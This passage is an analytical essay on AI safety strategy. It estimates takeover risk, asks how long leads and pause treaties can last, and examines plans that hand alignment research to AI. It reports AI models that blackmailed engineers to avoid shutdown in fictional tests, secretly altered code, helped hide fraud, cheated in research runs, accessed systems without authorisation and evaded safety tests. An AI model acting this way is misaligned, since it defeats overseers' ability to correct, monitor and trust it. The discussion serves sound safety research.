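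| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Chance of being in this situation | Chance of AI takeover if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
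| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 15% | 75% |

Together these estimates imply a 38% chance of takeover, and Plan D accounts for more than half of it. They also imply only a 15% chance of having a year or more for safety work. Greenblatt therefore wants most effort to go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds a few months and cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, while moving from Plan C to Plan A adds almost ten years and cuts it by another 13. The first few months may well be the most valuable, but the plans differ in more than time. A company willing to give up a six-month lead would probably also give its safety team more computing power and listen when the team found a problem.

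Plan A gets its ten years from rivals agreeing to slow down together, as in the *AI 2040* scenario, rather than from a lead. Plans B and C need a lead, and *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft research notes, describes Plan C in detail. In Plan C, a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. It pauses when its AI is capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, then spends most of the lead making that AI safe to rely on. It keeps some of the lead in reserve because the AI systems will also need time once they are doing this work. According to the notes, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 20%, so the estimates in the table are best read as rough guesses.

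### Countries that want to stay ahead

Some plans apply the same idea to countries. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by moving quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use that advantage to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined, until its opponents preferred joining to competing.

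Amodei didn't say how long the lead had to last. It ends when the opponents give up, which could take many years because building weapons and negotiating with a hostile state are both slow, even with excellent AI. The "temporary" lead is therefore the longest period in the plan.

Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is more specific. It argues that withholding chips could delay autocracies by a few years, and that democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* makes a similar case. It argues that a lead of one or two years would be much more useful than a lead of one or two months, because the United States could use part of it for alignment research.

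A national lead helps only if somebody restrains competition inside the country. If the United States is two years ahead of China but its leading company is two weeks ahead of the next, the leading company still can't pause for long. Plans that rely on a national lead therefore also need a law or agreement that covers every domestic developer.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead of its nearest rival. The rival keeps going at its usual speed and makes one month of progress every month. The leader slows down to a fraction s of the rival's speed. After t months the rival has made t months of progress and the leader s × t, so the remaining lead is

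L − (1 − s)t

The lead reaches zero after

L / (1 − s) months

A leader that is six months ahead stays ahead for six months if it stops completely, twelve months if it progresses at half its rival's speed, and twenty-four months if it progresses at three quarters of its rival's speed.

Slowing down more gently makes a lead last longer but doesn't produce more safety research. If a company slows down by moving people and computing power from capability work to safety work, a complete stop for six months frees six months of the company's full effort, and so does a year at half speed. A gentler slowdown is better for work that needs calendar time, such as watching how an AI system behaves over a year. Stopping later is better if more capable AI speeds up safety research, which is the main reason the roadmap in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* has the company wait before pausing.

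The formula also gives the largest slowdown that a leader can afford if it has to stay ahead for a given time:

| Lead at the start | Stay ahead for 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 17% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1 year | 33% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 3 years | 100% | 30% | 10% |

A six-month lead allows a slowdown of less than 2%, or about four working days a year, if the leader is to stay ahead for thirty years. Even a three-year lead, which matches the length of the best case in Plan B, allows a slowdown of only 10% over that period.

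In practice, a company can't use its whole lead to pause development. If it keeps two months of a six-month lead in reserve, it can pause for four. A company that pauses for six months when it is actually only three months ahead ends up three months behind a rival that may be less careful.

These plans also need a careful company to stay in the lead throughout the transition. If there is a 10% chance each year that the leader loses its place to a less careful rival or stops being careful itself, the chance that a careful company leads throughout is 73% for a three-year transition, 35% for a ten-year one and 4% for a thirty-year one.

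The formula treats the rival's speed as independent of the leader's, which isn't always true. If Chinese developers made most of their progress by stealing American models and algorithms, they would slow down whenever American developers did. The roadmap calls an early slowdown "basically free" in that case. A rival that only copies can never overtake the leader, but it can still deploy a stolen model recklessly.

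### The nuclear monopoly and first movers in markets

The best-known technological lead held by one country began on 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

American experts disagreed widely about how long the US monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime research, warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bomb, thought it could take the Soviet Union up to twenty years. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for one.

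Groves was counting partly on control of scarce high-grade uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply, and he believed the Soviet Union had little of its own. But Soviet engineers used poorer ore from Central Asia and eastern Europe, and spies gave them the design of the American plutonium bomb.

Four years also weren't enough to reach a stable arrangement. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but negotiations were deadlocked by the end of the year. The lead didn't grow either. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in November 1955. One case can't show how long a lead in AI would typically last, but it is a reason not to rely on the leader's own estimate, especially if that estimate assumes that rivals can't replace a scarce input or steal the design.

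Leads in ordinary markets used to last much longer. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long after commercial launch competitors began to enter the market for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

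Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage. Growing markets also helped. Knowledge moves easily in AI too, because researchers change employers and anyone can send queries to a competitor's model. But the figures measure the time until competitors entered, and a new entrant's product may still be much worse, so a company can keep a lead in quality well after its first competitor arrives.

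### How far ahead the AI leaders are now

Rivals in AI have usually needed months, not years, to catch up. The most detailed evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Other comparisons cover only skill in cyberattacks, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and work by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

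| Who is behind whom | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model behind closed models, same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models behind closed models, average in early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| The same for cyberattack skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| The same for cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
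| Chinese models behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Some of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that leads the open-weight group, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 days had passed. It will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

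The measured lead also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so the private ones are probably the better guide, and the real lead may be longer than most of these figures suggest. It may be longer still if the leading companies are holding back much stronger models, though their rivals may be doing the same.

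Journalists and analysts disagree about whether China is catching up. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Kimi K3 cut the gap between the US and China from a much-debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote the China specialist Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests it could widen to nine months. Even that is less than the one to three years of lead that Plan B would use up, so the US government would have to lengthen its lead first.

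Plan C has a bigger problem because it depends on a lead over the nearest competitor in any country. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch's index in October, with Google close behind. Anthropic set a new record in November. Judging by public models, no company has close to the two-to-nine-month lead that Plan C requires, unless its two closest competitors also agree to slow down.

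One developer recently made use of a short lead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released an open-weight model with similar skills and weak safeguards. The lead was useful because the defenders had work they could begin at once, but it would have done little for a plan that needed five years.

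### Using export controls to lengthen a lead

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of these controls hope to slow China down, which would help more than a one-off head start, because the leader uses up a head start by slowing down to work on safety. Suppose the controls hold Chinese developers to 80% of the speed that American developers could reach. American developers could then also work at 80% of full speed, put the rest of their effort into safety, and keep the same lead for as long as the controls worked.

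The controls have probably contributed to the large gap in computing power between the United States and China. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year worldwide. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach the present American total in a little over two years.

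Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways. One may be distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. One of the companies reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

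SCSP also reports that, while the controls were in force, the gap on Epoch's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. In a later comparison, it was 5. The controls didn't stop China catching up, but the gap might have closed completely without them. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that test scores can't show how much of the progress came from distillation.

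The case for export controls is strongest if the dangerous period is short. Chip factories take years to build, so a three-year transition might end before China could replace what it can't buy. Ten years might be long enough for China to move ahead in chips, as in Ord's sketch of 2035. A thirty-year plan that relies on the controls must assume that China still can't make competitive chips in 2056, which is a bolder version of Groves's assumption about uranium.

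### Does AI-driven progress widen the lead?

Defenders of these plans can reasonably reply to these calculations that the leader doesn't need to stay ahead for decades if its AI soon starts doing most of the research, because it will then pull away from everyone else. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* suggested that a temporary lead might become durable in this way, because AI systems can help make smarter ones.

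A company's lead in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If the leader's AI research output doubles every six months, it is twice the rival's. Once the leader's output has doubled every month for six months, it is 64 times the rival's. The rival still needs only six months to reach the leader's present level, because its progress speeds up at the same stage. If the leader stops for six months at that point, the rival closes the 64-fold gap.

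The same capability gap is a shorter lead in time when the leading models are improving faster, and Epoch AI's measurements show a mild version of this. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 would have been a lead of about seven months, but the measured lag was four months.

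A lead, measured in time, can also grow if the leader is faster than its rivals at the same stage, perhaps because it has more computing power on which to run AI researchers. Suppose a company is six months ahead and moves at one and a half times its rival's speed. After a year it is a full year ahead and can stop for twelve months before the rival catches up. But to gain that time, it has to run AI-driven research at full speed for a year before it has done the safety work the pause was for. That might be worthwhile if the extra year of progress is fairly safe, but not if the AI becomes uncontrollable during it.

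The gap shows little sign of widening so far, even though AI has been doing a growing share of research at the leading companies. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyberattack skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months across general capabilities in October 2025, and about four since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months without any closed developer slowing down. The trends may not continue, since it is easier to follow a leader than to overtake one. These figures would also miss any widening due to models the leaders haven't released.

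Even a company that gains a clear lead has to deal with its rivals. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* lists four possible endings. The leader could share a way of aligning superintelligence that is cheap enough for everyone to use, stay ahead of its competitors permanently, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. If safe methods remain expensive, competitors that are racing hard won't adopt them. Restrictions would need enforcement for as long as anyone could still build dangerous AI, and sabotage could start a war.

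The reply is therefore strongest in a three-year transition, where one company's AI might advance fast enough to bring about one of these endings before anyone catches up. In the ten- and thirty-year cases, rivals have also had AI better than any human expert for years. The original leader may still be ahead, but each rival's AI can now do most of what first made the leader's AI dangerous.

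## Testing plans that hand safety research to AI within a short period

A developer that uses its lead to work on safety may have only a few months, which is very little time for human researchers to solve alignment. Many plans therefore rely on AI to do most of the research. In these plans, developers start with AI systems that are about as good as human researchers but that nobody fully trusts. They check these systems as well as they can and use them to work out how to align more capable ones. Once AI is better than people at every part of this research, people hand the research over to it.

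*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes handing safety research to AI as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. In its account, researchers first confirm that one AI agent isn't scheming. Copies of that agent help gather evidence about its successor, which then helps assess the next model. The hope is that each increase in capability is small enough for the existing agent to handle. DeepMind's bootstrapping is the same idea.

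### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI turned the idea into a formal programme led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Their team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

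Leike described the schedule in *24*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023). The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. That left about a year for the AI to work on superintelligence. Leike wanted to automate at least 99% of the tasks, so that each person's output would grow a hundredfold. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work, output grows only tenfold. METR's finding that AI models design poor evaluations suggests that the remaining tenth might be evaluation design.

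The team lasted ten months. Quartz reported that Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. A later Fortune article (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August.

Some of them continued the research at Anthropic, and recent results suggest the team's schedule was fairly realistic. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had given Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small AI models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing fixes, training the small model and comparing scores. On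 deception, they closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20%, but the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

Anthropic also ran a test closer to one step in the chain, where a model works on the safety of a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours fixing an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

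These experiments had benchmarks to show whether a fix worked, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-understood faults. The whole plan depends on judging whether good scores mean a more capable model will be safe, which is much harder.

### Bumpers

In his 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Samuel Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a way to make that judgment without a deep theory of alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. In his proposal, developers train a model and examine it with about half a dozen largely independent tests. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again until the signs stop. They then keep monitoring the model after release.

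The essay limits its central hypothesis to "short timelines". Bowman expects that developers will need fairly few attempts to produce a model that passes, and that this model will very likely be aligned. Properly understanding alignment could take many years, and Bowman doubts that developers can wait that long given the competition.

How much a pass means depends on how often training goes wrong. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a dangerously misaligned model, and q the chance that such a model passes every test. If aligned models always pass and developers keep trying until one does, the chance that the final model is misaligned is

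pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose the tests miss 5% of misaligned models. If 10% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the chance that the model that finally passes is misaligned is 0.6%. That chance rises to 5% if half of attempts produce a misaligned model, and to 31% if 90% do. The same tests provide much less assurance as alignment gets harder.

The formula also assumes that the tests don't get worse with use. Bowman warns that each round of testing and retraining favours models that can evade the tests. An excellent set of tests might last thousands of rounds, but a set of only two or three might fail after a handful. Bowman also expects the approach to start failing once AI is substantially superhuman, because alignment will be harder and models may evade the tests in ways no person would think of. By then, early AGI should have automated much of the safety research, so Bumpers only has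 to work until AI finds something better.

### How much time each plan allows

| Plan | Period |
|---|---|
| Superalignment | Four years: about three to build the automated researcher and one to use it |
| Bumpers | No fixed length; it covers early AGI and ends before AI is substantially superhuman |
| Anthropic's automated researchers | No date; Claude might align its successors once it is better than the best human researchers |
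| Greenblatt's proposal | More than three years between AI that people can safely defer to and substantially superhuman AI |

Ryan Greenblatt made this proposal in response to an earlier plan by Bowman, which he thought needed a clearer end point. Greenblatt would aim for AI that can replace top human experts and that people can trust even on questions where they can't check its answers. Those systems should then have more than three years before anyone has to build substantially superhuman AI to stay competitive. Greenblatt had in mind five to ten years for the whole period of acute risk.

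Greenblatt's proposal fails if the period is shorter than three years, and somebody has to provide that time through a lead or an agreement. It could need much more time, because Greenblatt concedes that nobody has a very good method for producing AI as trustworthy as the proposal requires. The main plan for producing it is to do a huge amount of research with the AI systems that developers already have.

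### If the handover is decades away

A long delay is much less worrying if the cause is that AI stops improving. Leike told Filan that Superalignment might run late if models weren't capable enough to help, but that the problem would then also be less urgent. The pace of progress in 2026 makes that kind of delay unlikely. A more plausible delay is one where AI does most of the research for many years, but nobody can show that it is safe to stop checking its work.

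A longer transition can add risk by giving developers time to produce more generations of models. Suppose they produce a new generation every six months, and each safety assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. The chance of at least one mistake is 11% over three years, 33% over ten and 70% over thirty. This is the earlier formula for cumulative risk, with generations in place of years. If developers kept the same models for a decade, they would avoid most of this risk because they would assess few new ones.

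The assessments could be wrong even if no AI system is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI system doing safety research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

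Copies of the same AI model are also likely to share blind spots. If six tests each miss 20% of misaligned models and their misses are independent, only about 1 misaligned model in 16,000 gets past all six. But if 1% of misaligned models have some feature that defeats every test, at least 1 in 100 gets through and would then help to assess its successor.

Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so many organisations could be running AI researchers after ten years. If five of them each assess a new generation every six months for thirty years, they will make 300 assessments. Even with an error rate of 0.1% per assessment, the chance of at least one mistake is 26%.

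Competitors can also weaken a careful developer's standards. Bowman writes that a developer should decide how thoroughly to investigate a warning sign based partly on whether others are already taking much greater risks. Leike gave Filan the example of a company whose new system is probably aligned, though some experts are still worried and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. If tests remained inconclusive, the company would have to resist that pressure every week, or about 500 times over ten years.

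The Superalignment team lost its leaders less than a quarter of the way through a four-year plan. A thirty-year plan would outlast the careers of most of the people who started it, and their successors might not know why a particular test was designed as it was. In the later stages that Bowkis and colleagues describe, human researchers resemble a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. After twenty years of this, many reviewers may never have run an alignment experiment.

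**Rare failures.** Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, ten million similar tasks would produce about 200 incidents. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary work, which seldom involves hacking. But the search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case in them, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August.

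Monitoring may also get harder. Monitors found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the roughly 1,600 research runs in Anthropic's August study. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but future models might not. Developers can restrict what an untrusted AI system can do, but the restrictions have to work for as long as the system remains untrusted.

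### What researchers could do with the extra time

A longer wait would also remove Bowman's main reason for relying on trial and error, which is that a deep understanding of alignment would probably come too late. With ten or thirty years, researchers could pursue that understanding while using Bumpers. They would also see more failures in models still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and could build better tools for finding and fixing such failures.

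In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training. Most of that training used ordinary chats, whereas in the tests Claude acted as an agent with tools.

Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations like those in the tests reduced its rate of misconduct on three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

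Training Claude to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked better still. About 3 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) of this training matched the result of 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and also improved Claude's behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AI behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

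Some alignment training carries over to unfamiliar situations, but developers can easily misjudge how much. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations like those in the tests didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

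New failures also keep appearing. After Anthropic made progress on blackmail, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four other kinds of misconduct in simulations with leading models, including secretly altering code and helping to hide fraud.

The evidence on whether results carry over to new models is also mixed. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, Claude's methods recovered 97% of the performance that the weak supervision would otherwise lose, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

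The August study was more successful, and its fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic didn't test whether the fixes still work after extensive further training on other tasks. In a thirty-year chain with a new generation every six months, methods would have to carry over 60 times, or researchers would have to be able to replace each method before it fails.

### Leaving other problems to later AI

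If AI can take over alignment research, perhaps people can leave most other problems to it as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes and criticises the argument that people need to work only on alignment now. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can solve them.

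They agree that this is right for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand. But the example depends on how soon AI arrives. Suppose a team needs eight years to develop a drug, and a future AI could produce an equally good one almost immediately. If that AI arrives in three years, the team's work is wasted. If it arrives in ten, the team's work gets the drug to patients two years earlier, and if it takes thirty, 22 years earlier.

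Some problems can't wait even if the transition is short. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence that might have stopped them. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, no matter how good the advice is.

Some opportunities also disappear. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could agree now to share, but once one of them has superintelligence, that country will have much less reason to share.

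The case for leaving problems to later AI weakens the longer we have to wait for its help, because more of the problems will arrive first. That help could be late even though AI capability is advancing very fast, because the AI also has to be trustworthy and people have to use it. AI might be better than any human expert for years before a government is willing to follow its advice on a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that procurement rules and privacy concerns can keep officials from using the best models at all.

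Waiting still makes sense when a problem and the AI that could solve it are likely to arrive together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this applies to advanced nanotechnology, because they expect it to come late in a period of very rapid technological progress. If superintelligence takes thirty years, nanotechnology may well take that long too. An AI-assisted coup could happen much sooner, so a country that leaves that problem to superintelligence would be unprotected for those thirty years.

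## Testing plans that pause or slow AI development

If AI can't solve the most urgent problems soon enough, governments could gain time by agreeing to stop or slow AI development everywhere. A careful developer would no longer need a lead over its rivals, because they would have to slow down too. The plan would depend instead on how long the agreement lasted and how long its limits kept AI below a dangerous level.

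*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

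The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think governments should do. It details the kind of international deal that Greenblatt called Plan A, and uses the same name. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### What the two agreements restrict

MIRI's treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations (single additions or multiplications). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

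Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The treaty would move AI chips into monitored facilities and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only two weeks to reach 10^22. The chip limit would therefore make the ban hard to break, but a small group could still do runs that inspectors are supposed to monitor.

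The treaty also bans research that would make AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

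Plan A lets AI keep improving, though much more slowly than it could. Kokotajlo describes the timetable in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and stop AI development for about six months while they set up monitoring. They then cautiously let AI improve until it matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, when they pause again. Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment in guarded data centres, and regulators allow superintelligence only when they accept that it is safe. Even at this slower pace, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans still have paid work.

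The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

The two proposals call for agreements of different lengths, largely because of a disagreement about using AI to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on automated alignment research during a short pause, because early human-level systems may be untrustworthy or not capable enough, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without AI, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. Plan A includes building such systems, despite the risk, so that the agreement doesn't have to last as long.

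MIRI's draft treaty may already need changes, because it restricts training but not the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can substantially automate AI development, governments will also have to control how people run it, which requires more invasive measures. Claude led more than a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, so a treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

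### How quickly a cap on training wears out

A fixed cap permits more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, a training run at the cap after t years achieves as much as a run g^t times larger would have achieved at the start. The gain reaches 100-fold after

ln(100) / ln(g) years

MIRI's two thresholds are 100 times apart, so after a 100-fold gain in training efficiency, an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations could produce a model as capable as one from the largest run the treaty originally allowed. The table shows how long that gain would take at three rates of progress, and how much more effective training at the cap becomes over time.

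| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to a 100-fold gain | Gain after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 17.6 | 2 times | 14 times | 2,600 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 27 times | 59,000 times | 200 trillion times |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 216 times | 60 million times | Over 10^23 times |

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of threefold growth a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 3.5-fold. The thirty-year figures for the faster rates aren't forecasts, since efficiency would probably reach some limit first. But even ten years of threefold growth would make the cap almost meaningless.

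The plan therefore depends on the research ban, which would have to slow progress by about three quarters to bring annual growth down from threefold to 1.3-fold. Even then, the treaty's governing body would have to keep lowering the cap. After thirty years of 1.3-fold growth, the cap would have to be about 4 × 10^20 operations to hold capability at its starting level. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in 13 hours, and a single H100 could in nine days, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips.

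Efficiency can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body that reviewed its thresholds every few years could easily react too late to a similar discovery.

On the other hand, the gains people could make under the cap may be smaller than the measured ones. One commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, small training runs would improve much more slowly than the table suggests.

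### The chips that inspectors don't find

Plan A's supporters argue for finishing quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues that the world should get what it needs from the deal within a decade or two. The deal may collapse, somebody may be hiding chips, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible in the meantime.

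The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records should lead to many of the others. A country could use the remaining 1.5% for a secret military project, but the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter writing as one of those authors estimates that the secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The commenter gives it about a 10% chance of developing AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

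These estimates also depend on slow progress in algorithms. If efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, making up a thirtyfold disadvantage in computing power takes about 13 years. At threefold growth, it takes about three. Plan A worsens this problem by requiring companies to publish their research. Kokotajlo favours publication because outsiders could then spot dangerous work, and companies would gain less from racing to find better algorithms. Plan A partly compensates by relying for much of its progress on more chips, which a secret project cannot copy the way it can copy an algorithm.

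Another commenter on the announcement wants the opposite policy, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they know, as with nuclear weapons. This might slow research more than any measure in Plan A. Kokotajlo is open to stricter rules but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

Kokotajlo makes a good case that hidden chips don't make a deal pointless. If a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, then without a deal the leading companies, which have far more chips, could get there in months. This argument doesn't show that a deal should last long, and Kokotajlo concedes that over decades a secret project could do "all sorts of things".

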